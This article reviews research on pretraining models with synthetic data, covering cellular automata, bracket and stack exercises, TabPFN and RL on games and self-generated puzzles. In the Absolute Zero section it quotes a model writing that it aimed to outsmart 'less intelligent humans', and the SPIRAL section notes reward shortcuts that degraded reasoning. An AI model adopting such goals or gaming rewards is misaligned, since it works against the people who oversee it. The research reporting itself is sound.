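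Neither network was trained on natural data, but the learner's predictions of real text, images, speech and melodies improved steadily with more compute. The predictions improved much more slowly when Cowsik and colleagues instead drew programs at random from the same language. Their generator found programs for the Fibonacci sequence and for powers of three within 512 rounds, whereas random drawing would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. The choice of programs mattered, as the choice of tasks did in XLand.

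The learner could also work out new tasks from examples in its input. On addition, it first repeated common bytes, then copied numbers it had just seen. After about four examples it got the lower half of each sum's binary digits right, and after eight it got the upper half right as well. Models trained on unselected random programs showed little of this ability.

Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate partly by checking the loss on web text and DNA, so a little information about real data reached the models, as it did with Clune's teaching network. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Models trained on sentences generated from artificial grammars learned more about text and code than those trained on self-play, but less about images and sound.

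### Cellular automata before text

Most researchers have the less extreme aim of giving a language model a better start before it trains on text. They call this early phase procedural pretraining or pre-pretraining. One source of data for it is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at the same time by the same rule. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive.

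Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, published in March 2026, replace the hand-written rule with a small random neural network. They make each training sequence as follows:

1. **They fill a grid at random.** It has 12 by 12 cells, and each cell is in one of ten states. The edges wrap around, so a cell on the far left has neighbours on the far right.
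2. **They create a rule.** A small network with random weights looks at a cell and its eight neighbours and gives a score to each possible next state. The cell almost always takes the state with the highest score. Each sequence gets a new network, which never learns anything.
3. **They run the rule.** Every cell changes at once, again and again, producing a series of grids.
4. **They discard dull results.** The file compressor gzip shrinks repetitive data a lot and irregular data only a little. They keep a series if its compressed version is more than half the size of the original.
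5. **They turn the grids into tokens, the units a language model reads.** They cut each grid into 36 squares of 2 by 2 cells. A square can look 10,000 different ways, since each of its four cells has ten states, and each of these is one token.

A sequence holds up to 2,048 tokens, or about 53 grids. The first grid is random, so the model can't predict it. To predict later grids, the model has to work out the hidden rule from the earlier ones and apply it. It can't rely on remembering a rule from training, because almost every sequence has a new one.

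Lee and colleagues trained models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million of these tokens. They then replaced the layers that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers, since English needs a different vocabulary, and trained the models normally on web text, mathematics or code. They measured perplexity, the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

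In the main comparisons, models given the early phase finished with perplexity 4–6% lower than models trained without it. They also needed 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens to match the other models' final perplexity. The advantage lasted through the longest run, in which a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion tokens of text.

The automata also worked better than additional text. Lee and colleagues trained some models first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text, about ten times as much data as in the automata phase, and these models ended with a perplexity about 5% higher than those that had started with automata. They suggest that a model learns mostly shallow patterns from its first text, such as which words often occur together, whereas it has to infer a rule for each automaton.

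The gains on reasoning tests were smaller and less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of problems a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed collection of tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, did not improve significantly.

To find out which parts of the network produced the benefit, Lee and colleagues reset some of the weights to random values between the two training phases. The benefit shrank most when they reset the attention layers, which let a model draw on earlier parts of its input. Resetting the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, improved results on web text. Some attention heads find earlier occurrences of the current pattern, which helps a model copy what came next. After the automata phase, models had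 22 times as many of these heads as untrained models.

Training on more automata data did not always help more. With ten or more cell states, the gain peaked at a moderate number of tokens and then levelled off, while automata with two states kept helping for longer. The best level of complexity also depended on the data used in later training. Code, which compresses well, benefited most from fairly regular automata, and web text from more irregular ones.

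### Sorting, brackets and other simple exercises

*Procedural Pretraining* (Liangze Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, ICML 2026) compares a wider range of exercises. A model might have to sort a list, remove its duplicates, merge two lists or close brackets in the right order. Each exercise needs only a few lines of code to generate.

Jiang and colleagues began with very small transformers and found that different exercises taught different skills. In one test, a model saw 30 pairs of symbols, then the first symbol of one pair, and had to give its partner. Accuracy was about 10% without practice and 98% after practice with nested brackets. Practice with a cellular automaton was more useful for a form of addition. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the practice sequences, which kept the same symbols but destroyed their order.

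They then tested larger models on real data. About 2 million tokens of exercises, or 0.1–0.3% of the amount of ordinary data, clearly improved the models' predictions and took almost no extra computing. To reach the same loss, models trained on the exercises needed only 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the usual code and 86% of the usual mathematics. These models were trained on only about 650 million to 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary data, far less than a commercial language model. The exercises still helped in further runs with up to 1.3 billion parameters and about 10 billion tokens.

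Jiang and colleagues' results differ from Lee's on which layers account for the benefit. In Jiang and colleagues' models, the feed-forward layers mattered most for natural language and the attention layers for pure code. The two groups used different practice data, which may explain the difference, but nobody can yet explain well what transfers from sorting exercises to English text.

The location matters in practice because layers from different models can be combined. Jiang and colleagues built a small model using attention layers from a model trained to remove duplicates and feed-forward layers from one trained on a cellular automaton. After further training, the combined model averaged 89% on four algorithmic tests, compared with 57% for a model without the earlier training.

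### The stack and the queue

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, study one exercise in detail, the stack. A stack is a list in which the last item added is the first removed, like a pile of plates. The model reads a series of instructions to add a symbol ("push") or remove one ("pop"), then must give the final contents.

The stack and queue exercises can have identical instructions but different answers. One example is push A, push B, pop, push C. In a stack, the pop removes B, the newest symbol, so A and C remain. In a queue, the first item added is the first to leave, as in a line at a shop, so the pop removes A, and B and C remain.

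Shinnick and colleagues first trained small language models, with 135 million and 360 million parameters, on stack exercises, which made up about 1% of their training data. The models then trained on educational web pages and finally on questions that take several steps to answer. For example, a model must identify a film's director before it can say where the director was born. On MuSiQue, one of three such tests, the stack exercises raised the smaller model's score by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale of word overlap with the correct answer. Gains on the other two tests were smaller, and on one of them the larger model gained almost nothing.

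The gain was limited to questions in which each step depends on the one before. Performance did not consistently improve on questions that compare two separate facts, such as which of two people was born first. The models also did not get better at predicting text in general, and the larger one got slightly worse, so perplexity alone would not have shown the benefit of the early phase.

With the queue, the models did worse on these tests than models with no early phase. This is evidence against the idea that any practice in keeping track of things will help. One possible reason is that the queue exercise has a shortcut. The oldest symbols always leave first, so the most recently added ones remain, and a model only needs to count how many. In the example there are three pushes and one pop, so the answer is the last two symbols added, B and C. In a stack, the model has to work out which push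 each pop cancels, much as a reader matches brackets. This could explain why the queue teaches less than the stack, but not why it makes models worse than having no early phase.

Shinnick and colleagues also inserted the stack phase at different points in the text training. The gain was largest when the stack phase came first and smaller when it came in the middle, and there was no average gain when it came after all the text. The benefit of an early phase remained after billions of tokens of text. On an artificial task of following links from one symbol to the next, models given a stack phase after the text did worse than models given none.

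### Replications and larger runs

The most serious challenge came in October 2026 from *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, by Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues. They repeated the automata experiment in its original form and found a similar gain, with perplexity 5.4% lower. They then reduced the typical size of the random starting weights in the layer that represents tokens from 1 to 0.02, a setting that earlier work had left alone. Both kinds of model improved, but the one without automata training improved more, and the gap between them closed.

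Much of the original gain may therefore have come from repairing poor starting weights. Lee's group had tried to rule this out by comparing the automata with a method that imitates the simple statistics of trained weights, and the automata did better. Jiang's and Shinnick's groups also scrambled the weights after the early phase, keeping their sizes but not their arrangement, and lost most of the benefit. The scrambling results show that the early phase puts some real structure into the network, but they don't show that it beats well-chosen random starting weights.

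Stern and colleagues also asked whether the early phase is a good use of computing. When it was added without reducing the text training, brackets and automata helped models trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, roughly as much language as a person may learn from, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens. When the early phase replaced some of the text training, it never lowered the loss on text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, training on them repeatedly worked better than using some of the computing for synthetic data. In their largest run, a model with 881 million parameters and a budget of 50 billion tokens gained nothing from either brackets or automata.

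Stern and colleagues also give a possible reason for Lee's surprising comparison with extra text. Earlier experiments reset the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and restarted the learning rate after the early text phase. They found that this interruption hurts a model that just continues training on text, so the text models in Lee's comparison may have been unnecessarily handicapped.

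A month earlier, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, had reached a more favourable conclusion from larger models. They trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, in most cases after an early phase of training on interleaved brackets. Across three model sizes and four mixtures of text, code and mathematics, the brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points in nine of the 12 combinations. An early phase of ordinary text made almost no difference. The brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens of later training at 3 billion parameters and still brought some gain at 7 billion.

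Earlier researchers thought that training on brackets prepares a model for grammar, since clauses nest as brackets do. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent sign of this. The exercises that helped were those that improved the model's ability to retrieve information from far back in its input. The gain persisted when the team greatly increased the share of mathematics in the later training, but collapsed when they removed web pages from it.

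The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Stern's group found no lasting improvement in text prediction, while Yamaguchi's group reports higher benchmark scores without claiming that text prediction improved. Shinnick's group saw both results, with better answers to multi-step questions but no better perplexity. Several of the positive results also involve the same skill of finding and using something from earlier in the input.

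But Stern's group also tested its models on broad collections of tasks and found no consistent benefit there either. Yamaguchi's group kept the usual starting weights and ran most configurations only once, so its gains of one or two points could shrink against a better-tuned baseline. A fair test would combine the larger models with the improved starting weights and measure performance on multi-step questions as well as perplexity.

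The studies also disagree about forgetting. Stern and colleagues found that models forget what they learned from the synthetic data once they start training on text. Mixing synthetic data in throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve text prediction. Shinnick's group found that mixing worked much worse than an early phase of synthetic data. Both findings can be true, since a model may forget how to do a synthetic task but keep some habit it formed while learning it.

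Other researchers are trying the approach outside language. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes work in which training on symbol sequences from formal languages improved a vision model. It extends the idea to molecules, for which labelled data is scarce.

### Learning language last

Lee and colleagues hope that models will eventually do all their pretraining on clean synthetic data, then learn what words mean from a small, carefully chosen collection of text. They argue that natural language mixes knowledge with reasoning and passes on human biases. Jiang and colleagues also hope to separate learning to reason from learning facts.

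These experiments are far from training a model entirely in abstract environments. Automata made up only about 0.2% to 4% of the training data, and the rest was text, code or mathematics. An early phase of this size can make later learning faster or slightly better, but it can't teach a model facts about the world, such as that Paris is in France. The levelling-off with ten-state automata also suggests that a longer synthetic phase alone would not be enough.

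Bloem came closer to the reversed proportions. He trained a model on roughly 10 billion characters of synthetic data, then on Wikipedia or the Linux source code. It learned faster than a model that started from random weights and reached its final level about a million training sequences (around half a billion characters) sooner, but the two ended up at a similar level. The synthetic phase was thus about 20 times as long as the training it saved, and would be worthwhile only if many later projects could share the same pretrained model, as Bloem proposes.

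Cowsik and colleagues divide what a model can learn from natural data into universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, and contingent information, meaning facts that happen to be true of one particular world. Computation can supply unlimited universal structure, but contingent information has to come from the world itself, and they do not expect synthetic data to replace it. Their models improved with added compute at a rate comparable to models trained on natural data, which they cautiously take as a sign that universal structure accounts for much of what ordinary training teaches. This is still a guess, because the models were small.

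A model trained only on random programs has practically no information about people or places, but so far it can't do much either. The models with useful abilities were all trained on billions of tokens of human writing, so starting with a few million tokens of brackets leaves them no more isolated from the world than any other language model. If Lee's plan worked, the designers could at least choose which facts went into the final, much smaller collection of text.

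## TabPFN: a model trained only on invented tables that predicts real ones

Models trained only on random programs have had little practical use so far. The clearest exception is TabPFN, a neural network for tables. It was trained entirely on tables generated by a program, yet researchers use it on medical and scientific data, often with better results than standard methods.

TabPFN predicts missing values in one column of a table. A hospital might keep a table with one row per patient, columns for age, blood pressure and test results, and a last column for whether the patient returned within a month. The last column is filled in for past patients, and the model has to predict it for current ones. Engineers normally train a new model for each table. For about 20 years, their best choice was usually gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors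 of the earlier ones. TabPFN instead reads the labelled and unlabelled rows together and outputs all its predictions at once, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning.

### How to invent a table

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, a paper in *Nature*, describe a generator that makes each table as follows:

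1. It picks the number of rows and columns and a level of difficulty.
2. It draws a random causal graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each point stands for a quantity, and an arrow means that one quantity affects another.
3. It gives each arrow a random function, such as a tiny neural network with random weights or a decision tree with random thresholds.
4. For each row, it feeds random numbers into the points where the graph begins and passes them along the arrows, adding some noise at each one.
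5. It picks some points as the visible columns and one as the column to predict. The other points stay hidden.
6. It makes the table messier, for example by distorting some columns, rounding values into bands or deleting entries.

When a hidden point in the generator's graph has arrows to both a visible column and the target, the two go together, just as ice cream sales and sunburn do because both depend on the weather. Some graphs have separate pieces, so their tables include columns unrelated to the target. During training, the program hides the target in some rows, and the network has to predict it from the rest of the table.

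### Why this approximates Bayesian prediction

TabPFN stands for "Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network". In Bayesian statistics, a prior says how probable each possible explanation is before anyone looks at the data. A prior-data fitted network learns from data sampled from a prior, which in this case is the table generator. Write φ for one way of generating a table, D for the labelled rows, x for a new row and y for its missing label. The Bayesian prediction is

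p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ / ∫ p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ

Each explanation φ makes a prediction, p(y | x, φ). Its weight is its prior probability, p(φ), times the probability that it would have produced the labelled rows, p(D | φ). Solomonoff induction has the same form, with computer programs as the explanations.

Suppose a generator makes only two kinds of table. Both have one column, a blood reading that is high or low, and a label, ill or well. In a fifth of the tables, high readings are labelled ill and low readings well 90% of the time. In the rest, the label is a coin toss. A doctor has three labelled patients who all fit the pattern, and a fourth with a high reading. How likely is the fourth to be ill?

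Out of 10,000 invented tables, 2,000 are of the first kind, and in 1,458 of those (0.9³) the first three rows fit the pattern. The other 8,000 are coin-toss tables, and in 1,000 of them the first three rows fit by luck. In these 2,458 tables, the fourth row also fits in about 1,458 × 0.9 + 1,000 × 0.5 = 1,812 cases, or 74%. The formula gives the same answer:

(0.2 × 0.729 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.729 + 0.8 × 0.125) ≈ 0.74

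The network never carries out this calculation but, as with random programs, its average penalty is lowest when it gives the same answer. The penalty for each hidden label is −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The real generator produces too many different graphs and functions for the network to memorise an answer for each case, so it has to learn a general procedure that comes close to the Bayesian one.

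*TabPFN* (2025), a paper that explains the model of the same name to statisticians, compared it with LASSO, a standard method for predicting outcomes that depend on a weighted sum of a few columns. The model sometimes did better than LASSO even when the data met LASSO's assumptions.

### The *Nature* results

Hollmann and colleagues trained each final model on about 130 million invented tables, each with up to 2,048 labelled rows and 160 columns. Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. They then tested the models on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, predicting a category in 29 and a number in 28. They compared the results with those of other methods, including random forests, simple neural networks and three kinds of boosted trees, after tuning each method's settings for up to four hours per dataset.

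Without any tuning, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds on the category datasets and 4.8 seconds on the others, and on average it beat every competitor even after their four hours. CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, came closest:

| Target and settings | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Category, default | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Category, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Number, default | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Number, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

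The best method on each dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0, so these scores can make small differences in accuracy look large. With half the labelled rows, TabPFN also did as well as CatBoost at its default settings did with all of them. CatBoost still did better on some datasets, and it predicts much faster once trained. With 10,000 labelled rows and ten columns, it predicts a new row in 0.0002 seconds, while TabPFN takes 0.2 seconds.

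### Newer models and wider tests

The first TabPFN, from 2022, worked for tables of up to about 1,000 rows. *TabPFN-3* (May 2026), a report by Prior Labs, a company where several of TabPFN's creators work, describes the latest version, which also trained only on invented tables and handles a million rows if there are no more than 200 columns. When the report came out, this version beat every other single model on TabArena, a public collection of 51 real datasets. The report lists more than 200 published applications of TabPFN. The University of Freiburg says the software company SAP plans to buy Prior Labs.

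By September, Amazon had a stronger model, Mitra-v2. *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places it well ahead of TabPFN-3 and level with Google's TabFM, which has about 21 times as many parameters. Amazon originally trained Mitra-v2 only on invented tables, but by default eight copies of the model adjust their weights to each real dataset before predicting, so its results don't come from invented data alone. TabPFN-3 predicts without changing its weights.

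Broader tests have produced more mixed results. *Beyond IID* (2026), some of whose authors work at Prior Labs, compared three such models with eight traditional methods on 142 real datasets. At least one of the three clearly beat every traditional method on half of the datasets and tied with the best of them on another 20%. The traditional methods clearly won on the remaining 42. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) found that models of this type had the best average results on 94 biomedical datasets, but that boosted trees and well-tuned ordinary networks were often competitive. Another medical study states its finding in its title, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

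Training on invented data can also make a model's test results more trustworthy. *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) compared several models at predicting whether companies' earnings would rise or fall the next year. TabFM was more accurate than a language model fine-tuned for the task and several tree-based methods. A language model's training data may include what happened to a company, so the model could do well on past years by recalling the result. TabFM can't do this, because its training tables contained no real companies.

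### Does adding real tables help?

Further training on real tables can improve a model trained only on invented ones, so the invented tables had not taught it everything useful. In *Real-TabPFN*, Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025) took the model from the *Nature* paper and trained it further on 71 large real datasets, after checking that none overlapped with the test data. Its normalised score on the 29 classification datasets rose from 0.954 to 0.976. But training on about 97,000 small tables collected from the web made the model worse.

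Models trained only on real tables predict less well. In *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*, Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network on 250,000 tasks from each of several sources and tested it on 16 real datasets. They measured the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Source of training tasks | Average score |
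|---|---|
| Best invented source | 0.866 |
| Worst invented source | 0.833 |
| Real tables, predicting a random column | 0.844 |
| Real tables, predicting the usual column | 0.781 |

The two rows for real tables differ only in which column the network had to predict. Türkmen and colleagues think variety in the problems explains the gap, since a limited number of real tables with fixed targets gives the network the same few problems over and over, while a generator can keep producing new ones.

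Combining invented and real data also helped in studies of databases with several linked tables. In *PluRel* (2026), models trained on invented databases and then real ones did better on average than models trained only on real ones. *Path to Prior-Data Fitted Relational Models via Learned Latent Multi-table Representations* (2026) reports that training on invented data alone beat training on real data alone, and that training on both was best, but with the real data first.

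The advantage of adding real data may be shrinking as generators improve. On TabArena, TabPFN-3 leads a tuned version of its predecessor that had extra training on real tables by 72 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. But TabPFN-3 also has a new architecture and a longer training run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. A clean test would be to give TabPFN-3 the same extra training on real tables that Garg and colleagues gave the earlier model.

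### The designers' knowledge is in the generator

TabPFN works because its designers chose a family of invented tables that resembles real ones. They knew that outcomes usually have causes, that some columns are irrelevant, and that real tables contain outliers and gaps, and they built this knowledge into the program that generates the tables. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a network would learn nothing useful from a generator that made every possible table equally likely.

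Hollmann and colleagues also used real data to adjust the generator. They tried many settings, trained a model with each, and kept the settings whose models did best on a separate group of real datasets, so some information about real data reached the model indirectly, as with Clune's teaching network. TabPFN-2.5 was bad at predicting values that oscillate rapidly, so Prior Labs later added more such patterns to the generator. The company also added tables in which location or time matters, because many real tables record coordinates or dates.

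Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Prior*, measured how much the generator matters by changing it alone. By the ranking measure in the table above, a network trained on tables from the first TabPFN's generator scored 0.576 on real datasets, barely better than guessing. One trained on tables from the best version of their own generator scored 0.834. A basic version of their generator gave a score of 0.788. Combining several kinds of function within each table improved that score about as much as making the tables messier did, and doing both brought no further gain.

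The gap between 0.576 and 0.834 probably overstates the generator's importance. Bouadi and colleagues used only 40,000 training tables. Türkmen and colleagues used about six times as many, and models trained on their versions of the first TabPFN's generator scored over 0.85 on a similar set of tests. A poor generator may therefore slow learning more than it limits the final result. The training tables also don't have to closely resemble real ones. One of Türkmen's generators produced tables whose statistics were among the least like those of real tables, but a model trained on them still scored 0.846.

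The generator gives TabPFN general knowledge about how tables behave but no particular facts, such as that a fever is a sign of illness. Without labelled patients, the model has no basis for predicting who is ill, whereas a language model could guess from the column names.

### When real data fall outside the family

In the blood reading example, suppose that a high reading in the doctor's real table means the patient is well, a rule the generator never uses. The more rows the doctor adds, the more probability the Bayesian calculation gives to the coin toss, because the only alternative fits even worse. The prediction will still be 50% after a thousand patients, although a simple decision tree would find the reversed rule after a handful.

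Actual generators cover far more patterns than this, but they also leave things out. Bouadi and colleagues point out that the usual ones draw a table's labelled and unlabelled rows from the same source. In practice, a hospital may want predictions for its own patients when all the labelled rows come from other hospitals. *Beyond IID* includes many datasets whose test rows belong to groups missing from the labelled data, and traditional methods did better on them. The mismatch with the training tables is a plausible reason, though the study did not test it. The generator for TabPFN-3 does include tables in which the two sets of rows differ, but the study's main comparison did not include that model. Once someone discovers a gap like this, a designer can often repair it by changing the generator and training the model again.

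Table size is another problem, though the evidence on it conflicts. Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3 on 13 datasets with between 100,000 and a million rows, and it beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours. *Beyond IID* tested it on 22 datasets with more than 100,000 rows, and it did far worse than the traditional methods. Prior Labs tested only tables with at most 200 columns, the range it designed the model for, so the choice of datasets may explain some of the difference.

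### Fractals and noise for vision models

In *Replacing Labeled Real-image Datasets with Auto-generated Contours* (2022), Hirokatsu Kataoka and colleagues tried something similar with pictures. They generated images of fractals, shapes that repeat a pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and trained a network to identify which formula had produced each image. After further training on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, the network classified 82.7% of test photographs correctly. An identical network that had started with an even larger collection of real photographs instead of fractals reached 81.8%.

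Manel Baradad and colleagues had earlier trained networks on images made from various kinds of random noise. They found that the images needed plenty of variety and some of the structure of real photographs, but didn't have to look realistic. In *Procedural Image Programs for Representation Learning* (2022), they trained networks on abstract images drawn by 21,000 short programs. This closed 38% of the remaining performance gap between training on the best earlier computer-generated images and training on real photographs.

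Kataoka's result is about as strong as TabPFN's, but it depends much more on real data. The fractals only gave the network a better start, and it then adjusted its weights on more than a million photographs to learn what dogs and teapots look like. TabPFN needs only the labelled rows of the table it is given, because that table usually contains the pattern needed to make the prediction.

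## Language models trained on games and puzzles

Procedural pretraining gives a language model abstract data before it reads any text. Other researchers start with a model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, have it play simple games or solve puzzles, and test whether it gets better at mathematics. If it does, practice in a closed world can improve skills that are useful elsewhere, at least in a model that has already learned a lot about the real world.

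### How the training works

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model reads a puzzle or a game position, writes out its reasoning, and ends with an answer or a move. A program scores the result. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in attempts that scored above average, and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the others.

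Suppose a model tries a puzzle four times and earns 1 point for its only correct answer. The average score is 0.25, so training pushes the model towards the successful attempt with a strength of 0.75 and away from each failure with a strength of 0.25. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, the model learns nothing from the puzzle. Nobody shows the model how to reason, and every word of a successful attempt gets the same credit, including the useless ones.

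In gg-bench, language models only played against agents that had trained on the games. Here the language model itself does the training.

### SPIRAL: three small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a three-card poker game, and a simple negotiation game. All three games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The models receive the result of each game only at the end.

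The first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so training could reward a model for moving first rather than for playing well. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each result with the average for the same game and the same turn order. When they left out this correction, the models gradually stopped writing any reasoning before their moves, and their scores on other tests fell.

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base, a model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters that had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. After 400 training steps, its average score on eight tests, six of them in mathematics, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training on poker alone raised the average to 43.4.

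A copy of the model that imitated 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7, so imitation produced more than half of the improvement. Copies that played against a fixed opponent also did worse than those in self-play. One copy's win rate against a Google Gemini model rose from 0 to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off, apparently because it had found weaknesses specific to that opponent. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model worse.

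Liu and colleagues think the games teach habits of reasoning. A poker player considers what happens after folding and after calling, much as a mathematician tries n = 0, then n = 1, then n = 2. This case-by-case analysis became more common in both games and mathematics during training, and a language model that classified the transcripts found it in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions late in training. The increase does not show that the habit came from the games, since textbooks contain many examples of it.

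The game results suggest that part of the gain may have come from the base model learning how to answer a question properly. Before training, it won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player making random moves won 24.5%. A model that does worse than chance is probably failing to state legal moves in the required form. Self-play raised the model's average win rate across six games from 18.7% to 59.5%, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6%.

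### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) replaced games with programming puzzles that the model generates itself. The "Zero" means that people supplied no problems, but the model had already been trained on a great deal of human text and code.

Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might reverse a list and drop the first item, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 1]. The model writes the program and the input, and a computer runs them to find the output. The model then has to work out the missing part in one of three kinds of task:

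- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that gives the output. In the example, [1, 2, 9] would also be correct.
- **Induction:** write the program from several examples and a short description. The computer checks it on examples that the model has not seen.

The model also earns a reward for each problem it sets. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the problem, and otherwise 1 minus its success rate, so a problem it solves in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875. PAIRED's generator has a similar incentive to find problems that are slightly too hard for the learner.

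Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, went from an average score of 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics tests. The 14-billion-parameter version went from 20.2 to 43.0. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B only went from 3.4 to 6.8, though training it on human-written mathematics problems raised its score only slightly more, to 7.2.

Zhao and colleagues point out that six models trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. This comparison favors Absolute Zero, because four of the six started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model that already scored 37.0 and so had less to gain. The other two started from the same programming model as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, while Absolute Zero gained 15.2. But when Absolute Zero started from the general base model, it finished at 38.4, only 1.4 points above the instruction-tuned model.

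When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve problems, and not also to set better ones, its average mathematics score fell by 2.4 points. That is a smaller effect than one might expect from PAIRED or XLand.

During training, the Llama model once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and ask for more safety research. One sentence from a fairly weak model is little evidence of a dangerous goal. But it shows that a closed training environment cannot isolate a model from ideas it has already learned, since a puzzle about reversing lists doesn't mention humans.

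### ViGaL: Snake and mathematics

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both pictures and text, on two games, using a method they call ViGaL (Visual Game Learning). In one game, two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten board, and the model must name the best and worst next moves. In the other, the model sees two pictures of an object and must decide whether it has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. They generated 36,000 examples of each game. Snake is an abstract environment, but the rotation game is less clearly one, because its objects came from a 3D model generator that works from images and text.

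| Test | Before | After both games |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 |
| Arithmetic about scenes of 3D blocks | 54.9 | 81.7 |
| University subjects | 45.7 | 47.7 |

A model that another group had trained on mathematics problems scored 50.1 on the mathematics tests, slightly less than the model trained on games. Training on games hardly changed the model's general visual ability. When Xie and colleagues trained the model to imitate correct answers to the Snake problems instead of learning by reward, its mathematics score dropped to 38.0.

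The improvement in mathematics depended partly on hints in the instructions for Snake. GPT-4o had written these hints, which included measuring the distance to each apple along the grid. After training on Snake alone, the mathematics average was 49.4 with the hints and 48.0 without them, so most of the small gain came from practising mathematics that the instructions had supplied.

The hints do not explain the large gain on scenes of blocks, because the model scored 80.4 there without them. However, several models other groups had trained on mathematics or visual questions scored between 76 and 83 on the same tests. Very different kinds of training had similar effects, which suggests that the starting model was already close to solving these problems.

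### Where the skill fails to spread

Chess should be a good test of whether a language model can learn strategy from rewards, since a strong chess program can score every move. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. The models levelled off at solving 25–30% of puzzles, well below the 60–80% that Hwang and colleagues give for human experts. Showing the models 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 before the training did not help.

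Hwang and colleagues then gave the starting models a position and up to five moves, and asked for the resulting position. None of the models got any right. The test is strict, because one misplaced piece makes the whole answer wrong, but a player who can't follow the pieces can hardly plan ahead. Hwang and colleagues conclude that reward cannot make up for chess knowledge missing from pretraining. That may be true of a short training run on a language model, but not of learning in general. The network that scored the moves was about a tenth the size of the smallest language model in the study. It had trained on billions of positions rated by a chess program, and it solved 95.4% of the puzzles.

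*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, September 2026) tested more broadly whether skill at games carries over to other tasks. It compared three copies of Qwen3.5-4B trained with the same method: one on 100 games that display their boards as grids of text characters, one on 100 mathematics problems, and one on 100 coding problems. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles in areas such as algebra and logic, the starting model solved 56.0%, the copy trained on code 59.0%, the one trained on mathematics 62.3%, and the one trained on games 63.5%.

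The game training had no clear effect outside generated puzzles. Accuracy on recent mathematics competitions was 78.6% before and 78.4% after. On two tests of repairing real software, one score fell and the other rose, but both changes could be due to chance. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so the game-trained model's small lead over the mathematics-trained model on Reasoning Gym might not appear again if the training were repeated.

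Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, taught strategy more directly. They first used self-play to train separate programs that search through possible moves and replies in four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. They then turned records of the searches into written reasoning, and used it to guide a language model as it practised the same positions. The average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 24.1 to 36.6. It reached 33.9 in a control where the written reasoning came from a simple rule-following player that did no search, so about four fifths of the gain did not require expert strategy.

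Adding variants of the games with altered rules raised the final score further, to 39.2. This supports the idea that varied rules help, as they did in XLand.

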